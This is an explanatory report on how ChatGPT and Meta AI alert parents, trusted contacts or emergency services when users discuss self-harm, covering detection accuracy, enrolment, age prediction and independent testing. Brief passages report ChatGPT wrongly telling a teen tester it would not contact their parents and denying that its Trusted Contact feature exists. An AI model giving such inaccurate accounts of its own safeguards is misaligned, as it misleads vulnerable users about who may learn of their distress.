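# Trusted contacts, parental alerts and human handoff in consumer AI chatbots

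## What third-party escalation is and why chatbot companies adopted it

People use consumer AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta AI (the assistant in Instagram and Meta's other apps), to find information, do schoolwork or pass the time. Some also discuss their troubles with chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of American teenagers said they had got emotional support from one. Some of these conversations turn to suicide or self-harm. Since September 2025, OpenAI has responded to some of those by alerting someone outside the conversation, and Meta has done the same since July 2026.

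Third-party escalation means telling someone outside the conversation that a user may be in danger, or bringing that person in. The recipient is the person or service that the company contacts. Refusing a dangerous request or suggesting a break is not escalation, because no one else learns of the danger. Displaying a helpline number is not escalation either, although it comes closer, because another person does get involved if the user calls.

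### Four kinds of recipient

A company can turn to a parent or guardian, a trusted contact an adult user has named in advance, a crisis counsellor or clinician, or emergency services. The choice affects who has to agree, how much the recipient learns and how soon anyone could help.

Parents receive alerts about a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. Under the ChatGPT parental controls announced in OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation to link accounts, and the other accepts it. The teenager therefore agrees to the link, but not to each alert. When OpenAI's software detects possible self-harm, trained employees read the conversation (human review). If they see signs of acute distress, the company sends the parent a safety notification by email, text message and phone alert. This short message reports the concern without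 showing the conversation.

A parent in the next room could reach the teenager within minutes of reading such an alert, but how soon the alert arrives is less certain. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, the research arm of the charity Common Sense Media, issued its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. It reports that testers raised suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alert. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a family links its accounts, so most of the tests may have ended too early.

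For adults, both the user and the contact must consent in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature in which a user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and reviewers then decide whether to do so. The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, but a contact who is asleep or lives in another city may take many more hours to reach the user.

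Moving a user from the chatbot to a trained person, such as a crisis counsellor or clinician, is called a handoff. It is "warm" if the company connects the user directly and "cold" if the user only gets a number. The user usually consents on the spot, by calling, texting or accepting a transfer, and decides how much to tell. Help begins when somebody answers, which can be almost immediately, and that person has training that most parents and friends lack. But a counsellor on the phone cannot sit with the caller or take them to hospital.

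A company can contact emergency services without anyone's prior agreement. It makes a referral, which is a report on its own initiative, and police or other responders may then carry out a welfare check, a visit to see whether the person is safe. Companies reserve referrals for imminent risk, when they judge that serious harm is likely very soon, but their thresholds differ. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) reports more than 19,000 referrals from Facebook and Instagram in the previous year and announces that Meta is building the same ability for conversations with Meta AI, for both adults and teenagers. Responders can reach someone who has no family or friends nearby, if the company can tell them where to go.

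### From helpline numbers to notifications

Before these features existed, the standard response was the cold handoff. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) says the company had trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal intent by acknowledging the person's feelings, encouraging professional help and naming a helpline. The helpline was 988, the national Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, in the United States and Samaritans in Britain; elsewhere, ChatGPT pointed to an international directory. OpenAI's staff could already read the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others, and could refer imminent threats to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

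*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation that appeared in Khaleej Times, found that OpenAI's investigators had been searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

A helpline number costs the company little and leaves the user in control, but the user may be in no state to call it. The death of Sophie Rottenberg illustrates this problem. She was 29, had worked as a public health policy analyst, and died by suicide in early February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word "depression". But NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that she did not tell them, her best friend or her therapist how bad things were. She confided instead in ChatGPT, which played the role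 of a therapist named Harry. Months after her death, her friend found the log of nearly 1,800 pages on her laptop.

ChatGPT recommended 988 to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that someone with intent to die needs to be connected to a human trained in suicide risk assessment, and that chatbots do not provide that connection. The people who could have acted did not know, because Rottenberg had confided everything only to ChatGPT, which had no way to alert them. The mandatory reporting rules for human therapists did not cover ChatGPT, as Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* points out in connection with several deaths, and her own therapist had nothing to report.

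It is much harder to say that escalation would have saved her. At 29 she was too old for parental alerts. A trusted contact helps only a user who has named one, and she was hiding her condition from the people she would most likely have chosen. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, says in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that people who have never spoken of their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up, and that those seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to anyone else. If she is right, the trouble began long before any system would have sent a notification.

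Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue, but the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) describes the lawsuit as the first to accuse OpenAI of wrongful death. In a statement on 26 August, OpenAI did not name the case but referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" and listed most of the measures that followed: parental controls, easier access to emergency services, and an option for ChatGPT to contact a designated person in severe cases. It also raised the possibility of a network of licensed therapists whom users could reach through the chatbot.

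A week later, OpenAI gave itself 120 days to launch as many of these improvements as it could, while noting that the work had begun earlier (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). The lawsuit was therefore not the only origin of the features, but the timetable seems connected to it. Axios reported the parental controls, which arrived on 29 September, as a response to pressure from bereaved families. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, faced similar lawsuits and announced that autumn that it would instead end open-ended chat for users under 18.

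Alerts to a contact chosen by an adult user took longer. OpenAI began to roll out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026, more than four months after the 120 days ended. In February 2026, as Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, Meta's Instagram said it would alert supervising parents whose children repeatedly searched for terms clearly associated with suicide or self-harm. In July Meta extended the practice to conversations with Meta AI, at first in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada.

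By then the alerts were also starting to cover more subjects. In an update of 13 July 2026, OpenAI added an alert to parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, and in August it announced notifications about eating disorders.

### How many users, and how many false alarms

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives the best-known measure of the need for third-party escalation. It estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people.

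OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the figure might change materially as its methods improved, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when what is being measured is so rare. The estimate is also based on what people write, so some of the 1.2 million may have been in no immediate danger, and it will have missed others who were in danger but gave no explicit sign.

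Later, larger totals use the same percentage. In August 2026, NPR applied it to 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users by September 2026, which would give 1.5 million if the rate had held, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) called such conversations rare and gave no new estimate.

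In a test described in OpenAI's October release, the model's answers met the company's standards 91% of the time on more than 1,000 conversations picked for their difficulty. ABC7 Bay Area reported the remaining 9% as how often ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines. OpenAI stated that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use.

Because these conversations are rare, any system that tries to detect them can raise many false alerts, even if it is accurate. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 10 of them are in real danger. The base rate, the share of a population that has the condition a test looks for, is 1%. If the company's software flags 9 of those 10 people, its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 90%. If it also mistakenly flags 10 of the 990 people who are not in danger, its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly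 leaves alone, is about 99%. Of the 19 alerts, 9 concern someone in danger, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 47%.

So software that is right about nearly everyone still produces more false alerts than true ones, and the share of false alerts grows as the base rate falls. If the base rate were 0.15%, as it would be if OpenAI's estimate measured real danger, 15 of every 10,000 users would be in danger. The same software would catch 13 or 14 of them and wrongly flag about 100 of the other 9,985. Its positive predictive value would drop to roughly 12%, meaning that about one alert in eight would be correct. Across a billion users, it would wrongly flag some 10 million people every week.

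These accuracy figures are hypothetical, but OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its October release, where it calls positive predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall". OpenAI writes that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

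This is the statistical case for human review. In the example, one in eight people whose conversations are flagged is in danger, compared with about one in 670 in the population the software searched. An employee who reads only the flagged conversations can remove most of the false alerts with even moderately good judgement. But review takes time, and a reviewer will sometimes dismiss a real case. Staffing also limits review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Notifications to families and friends can go out only for users who have enrolled. This group is far smaller than the whole user base, and its base rate may be higher or lower than 0.15%.

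Even with reviewers, a company has to decide how sure it should be before it tells anyone. OpenAI and Meta have both said that they would rather alert a parent needlessly than stay silent, and Meta alerts the parent even when its reviewers find the teenager's intent ambiguous. That may be reasonable when a mistake usually results in a frightened parent and an awkward conversation. The argument for acting despite doubt is weaker when it means sending police to someone's home, or when the teenager fears the parent.

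## Linking a parent or guardian to a teenager's account

Parents get alerts only if they have enrolled, by linking accounts in ChatGPT or by using Instagram's supervision tools for Meta AI.

### How ChatGPT links two accounts

According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the person sending the invitation opens the parental controls in the settings and enters the other person's phone number or email address. The other person then receives a link to accept. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. If the parents live apart, only one of them will get the alerts, and OpenAI has no second adult to tell if that parent is asleep or travelling.

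OpenAI also checks who the parent is. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), a company representative says the checks keep a teenager from being linked to the wrong adult or to someone with bad intentions. They can take several hours but are often much faster. The representative said the checks delay the linking itself, whereas the help page places the wait of "up to a few hours" after linking. Either way, alerts may not work on the first day.

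Once the accounts are linked, the parent gets a page of settings. A filter for sensitive content is on by default, as are voice mode, image generation, the Health feature (which can connect to a teenager's health data) and the use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, is on by default in most places. Quiet hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and study hours, when new chats open in a tutoring mode, are off until the parent sets them. The teenager can see the settings but cannot change them while the accounts are linked.

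Linking does not let the parent read anything the teenager writes, either live or afterwards. OpenAI's support staff will not share a transcript even when a parent asks about an alert.

Safety notifications are on by default. Parents could opt out of them when the controls launched, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), and can still choose how to receive them.

Either person can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, OpenAI tells the parent, but the alerts stop and the parent loses control of the settings. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older. OpenAI then notifies both and removes the controls. The parent can send a new invitation, which the account holder may ignore.

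### What triggers an alert

A parent with a linked account may hear from OpenAI in these situations:

- Reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm.
- Reviewers find behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health problem.
- OpenAI permanently closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence, a case that Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, reported in July.
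- ChatGPT ends a conversation, or temporarily suspends the account, because of a serious concern about violence or harm to others. OpenAI is introducing these alerts gradually, so some families do not have them yet.

Coverage also depends on how the teenager is using ChatGPT. The alerts about disordered eating apply only to ordinary chats, not to the Work and Codex modes, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks and writes code. The alerts about ended conversations and temporary suspensions exclude those modes and voice conversations.

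Unlike the first two alerts, the alerts about violence tell the parent about something OpenAI or its software has already done to the account. OpenAI says they may follow a different review process.

The notifications name the type of concern and any action taken on the account, and may include sources of support. Two that testers received in August and September 2026 gave the child's name and the subject, but not the time of the conversation. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the full text of the assessment by its Youth AI Safety Institute, argues that an alert is hard to act on without the time. The parent cannot tell whether the teenager wrote the message ten minutes ago or the day before, and so cannot judge whether to leave work at once or wait until the evening.

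### Meta AI and Instagram

Meta shows parents more of a teenager's ordinary use. The American Bazaar (2026) describes an "Insights" tab in Meta's supervision tools, which lists the kinds of topics a teenager has raised with Meta AI over the past week on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. The categories are broad, such as School, Entertainment, and Health and Wellbeing. A parent who taps Health and Wellbeing can see that the teenager asked about fitness, physical health or mental health, but not the exact conversation.

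A clear reference to hurting oneself, even a subtle one, can trigger Meta's separate alerts about suicide and self-harm. For now, employees check every chat that the software flags before Meta alerts anyone. Meta says it is doing this while it improves its detection, so the manual review may not be permanent. The company planned to offer the alerts to supervising parents worldwide by the end of 2026.

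The chat alerts grew out of Instagram's alerts about repeated searches for suicide or self-harm terms. Ortutay (2026) reported in *As Meta battles addiction claims in court* that parents receive the search alerts in their Instagram account and by email, text or WhatsApp. Instagram already hid the results of such searches from teenagers and directed them to helplines. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* that Meta extended the search alerts to Facebook in late October 2026.

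Meta alerts parents more readily about chats than about searches. A single search does not trigger an alert, and the company said in February that sending too many needless notifications would make notifications less useful. With chats, it alerts the parent even when the teenager's meaning is unclear. The difference is defensible because a search term reveals very little. A pupil writing an essay and a pupil in despair may type the same two words, whereas a reviewer who reads a conversation has some context. But parents who receive both kinds of alert may not realise that the thresholds differ.

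| Product | What the parent sees | Who can switch it off | Does a person review alerts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, linked account | Settings, and alerts about self-harm, disordered eating and some action over violence; no conversations | Either side can unlink; OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does | Yes for self-harm and disordered eating; violence may follow another process |
| Meta AI, through supervision | Topic categories for the past week, and alerts about suicide and self-harm; no exact conversations | Parents must use supervision; Meta's July announcement does not say who can end it | Yes, every flagged chat |
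| Instagram searches, through supervision | An alert after repeated searches for suicide or self-harm terms | As for Meta AI | Meta's July announcement does not mention review |

Some companies have barred teenagers from certain chatbots, as Character.AI did with open-ended chat. Meta had planned to let parents block individual AI characters, which are chatbots with distinct personalities, but in January 2026 it paused teenagers' access to all of them while it redesigned the feature. Blocking access means the company doesn't have to decide when to alert a parent about those conversations, but it works only if the company knows which users are teenagers.

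### Topics or alerts, opt-in or required

A weekly list of topics gives parents something to talk about before there is any crisis, and it does not depend on software recognising danger. But the list is vague, since "mental health" could cover a psychology assignment or a plan to die, and a summary of the past week is no use in an emergency. Alerts give the teenager more privacy because they disclose nothing in an ordinary week, but the parent then relies entirely on the company to notice danger. Meta offers both, which gives parents some protection against a missed alert but means the company reports on every supervised teenager who uses the chatbot.

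Enrolment is voluntary at both companies. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but Common Sense Media found that OpenAI does not verify this at sign-up, and a teenager can use ChatGPT with no parent involved. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI either to require linking for teenagers or to find a way to notify someone about those who are not linked. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, made a broader objection to Instagram's search alerts. He told Ortutay that all children deserve protection whether or not their parents use supervision, and that a product that is unsafe without a parent's intervention should not be marketed to teenagers.

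Golin's point is a good reason not to treat alerts as a substitute for a safer chatbot, but it doesn't settle whether linking should be compulsory. Compulsory linking would reach families that never look at the settings, but it would shut out teenagers who have no parent able to enrol, or whose parent is a danger to them. It would also give other teenagers a reason to claim to be adults. A company could instead require a parent's permission for particular features, as Meta does for live broadcasts by Instagram users under 16.

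ChatGPT lets a teenager unlink their account but notifies the parent, which at least gives the parent a reason to ask what happened. However, the protection ends just as the parent finds out, and a teenager may be most inclined to unlink right before saying something they want to keep private. Requiring the parent's consent would keep the alerts on, but the teenager might stop confiding in ChatGPT. The present rule suits a family in which the teenager broadly accepts the arrangement.

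### How many families enrol

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, its set of features for users aged 13 to 17, in August 2026. At the time, nobody outside the company knew how many families had linked accounts. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by Torney and Radesky, lists that number as an open question, along with how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send them. It also warns that parental controls on social media do not help most families, because people do not understand or adopt them.

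Snapchat's figures support the warning. Its Family Center, which gives parents some view of whom their children interact with, also requires the teenager's agreement. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snapchat's parent company, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in written answers that about 200,000 parents used the tool and about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts (Spiegel, 2024, *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel*). Snapchat had about 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17 worldwide in 2023, so roughly 0.7% of teenage users, or one in 150, had linked their accounts.

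Using a smaller denominator gives a higher share. *Written Senate Congressional Testimony of Evan Spiegel* (2024) puts the number of American teenagers on Snapchat at more than 20 million. Even if every linked teenager lived in the United States, the share would be at most 2%.

The only figure for Instagram dates from the end of 2022. Social Media Today quotes a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision by then. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in August 2026 in a case that 29 American states had brought against Meta. According to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, he could not recall whether the company had ever disclosed the share of teenagers' accounts with parental controls turned on.

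In the same trial, internal documents showed that 1.8% of teenagers had adopted Take a Break, which reminds users to stop scrolling, and 8.7% had adopted Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. Teenagers use these optional tools themselves, so they are not parental controls, but they show how much adoption depends on the default setting. Meta's director of product design for Instagram conceded that the company knew fewer people would use the tools if they were off by default. George Volichenko, a former data scientist, testified that Meta's leadership did not approve turning on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers, and that the setting was hard to find. Mosseri replied that usage had since improved significantly, and that Meta later turned both features on by default in its accounts for teenagers.

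According to the testimony, Meta announced in 2021 that more than 90% of teenagers who set break reminders kept them on, but did not mention that only 1% or 2% of accounts had set them. If OpenAI or Meta publishes figures for parental alerts, it could similarly report, truthfully, that nearly all linked families stay linked, even if hardly any families link in the first place.

Alerts can only help teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. Suppose 1,000 teenagers who use a chatbot are in serious danger. If 1% of them have linked accounts, even perfect detection would lead to alerts about only 10. If 10% do, it would lead to alerts about 100. The real proportion for ChatGPT could be higher, since a warning about suicide may matter more to parents than a list of their child's friends, and parents who are already worried have the strongest reason to enrol. It could also be lower among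 the teenagers who most need alerts, if those who hide their distress from their parents also decline the invitation to link accounts.

### Late and missing alerts

For the families that do enrol, the next problem is whether the alert comes. Common Sense Media tested this in two ways.

The first test, on newly linked accounts, produced no alerts. Testers used free accounts with no history to pose as four teenagers aged 13 to 17: one who was suicidal, one who self-harmed and two who had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them contained explicit disclosures.

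After OpenAI pointed to the delay on new links, the testers checked their records. Some accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours OpenAI told them was needed, but others had been linked for longer. Common Sense Media stands by its conclusion but does not say how many accounts were in each group. The delay cannot explain missing alerts on the older links, but if there were only two or three of those, the test is weak evidence about how the alerts work after the first day.

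The second test ran for weeks, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers sent 990 prompts about 13 clinical conditions from one linked account. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline. The parent's account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a different account, of which 251 called for a crisis resource. The parent's account again received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of the testing on that subject.

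The later result was better than the Tech Times UK headline figure of two alerts in 450 prompts suggests. The assessment covered conditions such as psychosis and substance use, for which OpenAI does not promise alerts, and no parent needs a separate message for each of 251 prompts. On the two subjects that the alerts do cover, the parent received one within the hour. The more serious failing is that OpenAI did not repeat either alert, although the testers kept discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A parent who had talked to the child after the first message and been reassured would not have learned that the danger continued.

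The improvement in speed may be real, but the only evidence is one account from before the launch and one from after it. Alerts about disordered eating did not exist during the earlier round. OpenAI announced them on 18 August, and Common Sense Media reports that they began working on 10 September. Between those dates, parents who had read the announcement could have thought the alerts were already working.

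From the two tests, Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on a build-up of worrying conversations, and that a teenager's first disclosure may go unreported even if it is explicit. Other explanations also fit the results. The account that produced the later alerts had a long history but was also paid, while the accounts that produced no alerts were free and newly linked. To separate these causes, testers would need to make the same disclosure from an account with months of innocent use and a long-established link. That test would also cover the case that matters most to parents, in which a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework all year writes one night about wanting to die.

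According to the assessment, parents were alerted faster in earlier tests of AI mental health apps built for teenagers, where an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Common Sense Media accepts that a global product like ChatGPT may reasonably work differently. A parent is also less likely to miss a call than an email.

Testers found another fault on a linked account with notifications turned on. ChatGPT told a tester posing as a teenager that it would not contact their parents. The model itself does not send the alerts, but a teenager could hardly be expected to know that, and one who believed the answer would not realize that their parents might learn of the conversation.

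OpenAI consulted Common Sense Media while designing these controls, and in 2025 the group's head of AI programmes, Robbie Torney, called them "a good starting point". The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, but keeps editorial control of its results. OpenAI checked a draft of the assessment for factual errors.

### When ChatGPT gets the age wrong

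Parental controls are for teenagers' accounts, so they also depend on identifying which users are teenagers, but some users give a false age when they sign up. OpenAI began using software to estimate users' ages on 20 January 2026 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The software uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If the software estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT turns on the teenage version, even if the person gave an adult's date of birth.

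When the software identifies a user as a teenager, it adds content safeguards but does not link a parent. The teenager has nobody to receive an alert until the teenager and a parent connect their accounts.

The software sometimes mistakes adults for teenagers and teenagers for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teenage version and worried about their privacy if they tried to leave it. OpenAI expected some of these errors, and said in 2025 that it would apply the teenage settings when it was unsure. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult can correct the mistake through an outside company, Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. The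 adult loses some features until they prove their age, but no parent is alerted by mistake.

The opposite error leaves a teenager with an adult's account. Common Sense Media tested for this error on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, with many references to middle school, puberty and needing a parent's permission. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT repeated this age correctly in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teenage version. A parent who saw such a reply could wrongly conclude that the protections were on.

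A week is a short test for a system that considers how long an account has existed, and OpenAI does not say how quickly the system should react. The software might therefore have caught these accounts later. But when a user says "I am 13", the system has little need to infer age from patterns of use. Because OpenAI's policy is to choose the safer option when in doubt, that statement should have carried a lot of weight.

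A third error can end an existing link. If ChatGPT wrongly classifies a linked teenager as 18 or older, it disconnects the accounts and the parent stops receiving alerts. The parent is notified but cannot correct the error. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that only the teenager can verify their age, and that the family may then have to link the accounts again. Restoring the alerts therefore depends on the teenager choosing to give up an adult account.

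## Letting an adult choose a trusted contact

Adult ChatGPT accounts have no linked parent, so OpenAI can alert a friend or relative only if the user has already named that person through Trusted Contact.

### From invitation to notice

In the settings, the user enters one adult's name and email address, adds a phone number if they wish, and ticks a consent box. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* recommends talking to the person first and suggests wording for users who find that hard. The contact must be 18 or older (19 in South Korea) but does not need a ChatGPT account. An invitation explaining the role arrives by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the app, and the feature becomes active if the contact accepts within a week. To correct a phone number later, the user has to remove the contact and invite them again, and has no active contact until that person accepts.

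When OpenAI's software later flags a conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that the contact may be notified and suggests opening lines for reaching out to that person directly. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the contact a short notice, with a target of under an hour.

OpenAI promises in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that it will not send a conversation to human review or notify the contact unless the user has received the warning. This promise presumably applies only to the trusted contact feature, because OpenAI's staff also read some conversations for other reasons, such as threats to other people.

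The rule means that nobody should learn from a worried friend that OpenAI has sent a notice about them. It also gives the user a chance to tell the friend first, which may be the best outcome. But the warning arrives when the user is at their lowest, and some people may read it as a threat and stop writing. Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI's help pages do not explain whether doing so during a review cancels the notice. The steps OpenAI describes also do not include a second message confirming that a notice has gone out, so a user could be left wondering whether their contact has been told.

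OpenAI has also changed how it describes the trigger. Its May 2026 launch post referred to users who may have discussed harming themselves, while the later help page refers only to suicide. This may be just a change of wording, but people who injure themselves without wanting to die cannot tell from the help page whether the feature covers them.

Trusted Contact is available in most countries, but only on personal accounts. It does not work in the shared workspaces that OpenAI sells to companies and universities, and as of September 2026 it did not cover voice conversations. Someone who has enrolled could easily assume that it protects them whenever they use ChatGPT.

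The measure Meta announced for adults in July 2026 was instead referral to emergency services. When a message is ambiguous, a phone call from a friend is a much gentler response than a visit from the police.

### What the notice tells the contact

OpenAI has published a sample notice. It names the user and tells the contact that this person recently "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". It explains that the user listed them as a contact, asks them to reach out, and links to advice on starting the conversation. If there is immediate danger, the contact should call emergency services or a helpline.

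OpenAI limits what it asks of the contact, telling them that they are "not responsible for keeping them [the user] safe" and do not have to act as a counsellor. This should reassure people who would otherwise refuse the role. The message still carries moral weight, though, because the contact may be the only person who knows for an hour or a night.

The notice also includes a warning from OpenAI that its systems may misinterpret a conversation and that the notice may not reflect how the user feels at that moment. The warning is justified, because any such system produces many false alerts, and it gives the contact a reason to ask before assuming the worst. But the contact doesn't learn how often the notices are wrong, so one contact may rush to the user's home while another may decide that the software misunderstood a joke.

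The contact sees none of the conversation, learns only that it took place "recently", and is not told whether the reviewers thought the danger was immediate. Common Sense Media complained that ChatGPT's alerts to parents are hard to act on without a time, and the same complaint applies here. Adding the time would reveal almost nothing private. Whether to include the reviewers' view of the urgency is a harder choice, because it would disclose more and a reviewer who had seen only text might wrongly reassure the contact.

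OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* gives much fuller advice. It suggests starting gently, in private, by asking the person how they are. If the contact is worried about suicide, they should ask about it plainly. OpenAI notes that research has found asking does not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour. If the answer is yes, the contact can ask whether the person is thinking of acting today or soon, and what would help them feel safe. OpenAI advises against minimising the person's feelings or making them feel guilty about the people who love them. The contact can offer to call a helpline with them, and should agree on a time to talk again.

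Most of this is sensible and specific, but the suggested openings are a little awkward. None mentions the notice, and in one the contact says that the user has not seemed like themselves lately. ChatGPT has already warned the user that the contact might get a notice, so a user who receives an unexpected call an hour later will probably guess the reason, and may trust the caller more if the caller mentions the notice early on.

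### If the contact is asleep, unwilling or frightened

The one-hour target covers only the review. The notice then goes out by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the app, all of which a sleeping person can miss. OpenAI recommends choosing someone who is usually easy to reach, and warns users not to rely on the feature alone. If the contact has read the notice but cannot reach the user, OpenAI suggests trying another trusted person, but this does not help if the contact never sees the notice.

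A second contact would reduce this problem. Suppose a contact sees a night-time message within an hour 60% of the time. If the user had two such contacts, and their chances were independent, at least one would see it within the hour 84% of the time. The gain would be smaller for a couple who sleep in the same room, and larger if one contact lived in another time zone.

At present, each account can have only one trusted contact, and the feature doesn't ask that person to confirm that they have read the notice. If OpenAI allowed a second contact, another person would learn something very private, and each contact might assume that the other had called. OpenAI could avoid some of this by asking the first contact for confirmation and writing to the second only if none came. The user would choose the order.

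People who do not want the role can easily decline it when they are invited. The user is told only that the person is unable to be their contact, which could also mean that the invitation expired. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, a user cannot reinvite someone who has actively declined. This protects people from repeated invitations, but a friend who declines in surprise cannot accept later, after talking it over with the user.

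A contact who accepts but later wants to leave must write to OpenAI's support staff, and the removal can take up to a week. During that week, a former partner who wants no more contact with the user could presumably still receive a notice about them. OpenAI describes no further step if the contact reads the notice and does nothing.

A frightened contact may overreact, for example by calling the police when talking to the user would have been enough, or by turning up at the user's home in a panic. OpenAI points out that a contact can call a helpline for guidance. The helpline's counsellor will be trained, but will know no more about the user's conversation with the chatbot than the contact does.

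### Who signs up

OpenAI says adoption has been good but has not given a number. Many users may not know the feature exists. When NPR tested it in September 2026, ChatGPT did not tell users about it and at first denied having it. The denial is especially unhelpful because OpenAI tells users they can ask ChatGPT to check the status of their contact or explain how to manage it.

Experts disagree about how much the feature will help. In OpenAI's announcement, Arthur Evans, the chief executive of the American Psychological Association, said that social connection protects people in distress, and that identifying someone in advance can make it easier to seek support. Munmun De Choudhury, a professor of interactive computing at Georgia Tech, called the feature a step forward. Neither is independent, since Evans's association worked with OpenAI on the feature and De Choudhury sits on the company's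 expert council. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman was more doubtful, because people who feel they are a burden may not enrol.

Lockman's objection is plausible, but people can enrol while they are well, which is the main reason for asking in advance. Psychiatric services and universities have asked people to plan for a crisis, and their experience gives some idea of who agrees.

### Psychiatric advance directives

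A psychiatric advance directive is a legal document that a person completes while well enough to make decisions, stating how they want to be treated if they later become too ill to choose. They can use it to appoint someone to decide for them. Some forms, including California's since 2003, also let them name who should be told during a mental health crisis.

Few people complete these documents without help. *Psychiatric Advance Directives Among Public Mental Health Consumers in Five U.S. Cities* (2006) surveyed 1,011 outpatients at publicly funded services. Depending on the city, 4% to 13% had a directive, while 66% to 77% said they would want one if somebody helped them. Interest was higher among patients who had recently thought about, talked about or attempted hurting themselves. This is some evidence that people at risk are willing to plan ahead, although directives, unlike Trusted Contact,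 also appeal to patients because they can protect them from treatment they do not want.

*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 394 people in France with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had been in hospital against their will in the previous year. Half were offered help with a directive from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness whose job is to help others. In that group 54.6% completed a directive, compared with 7.1% of those who received only information about directives. The group offered help also had fewer compulsory admissions.

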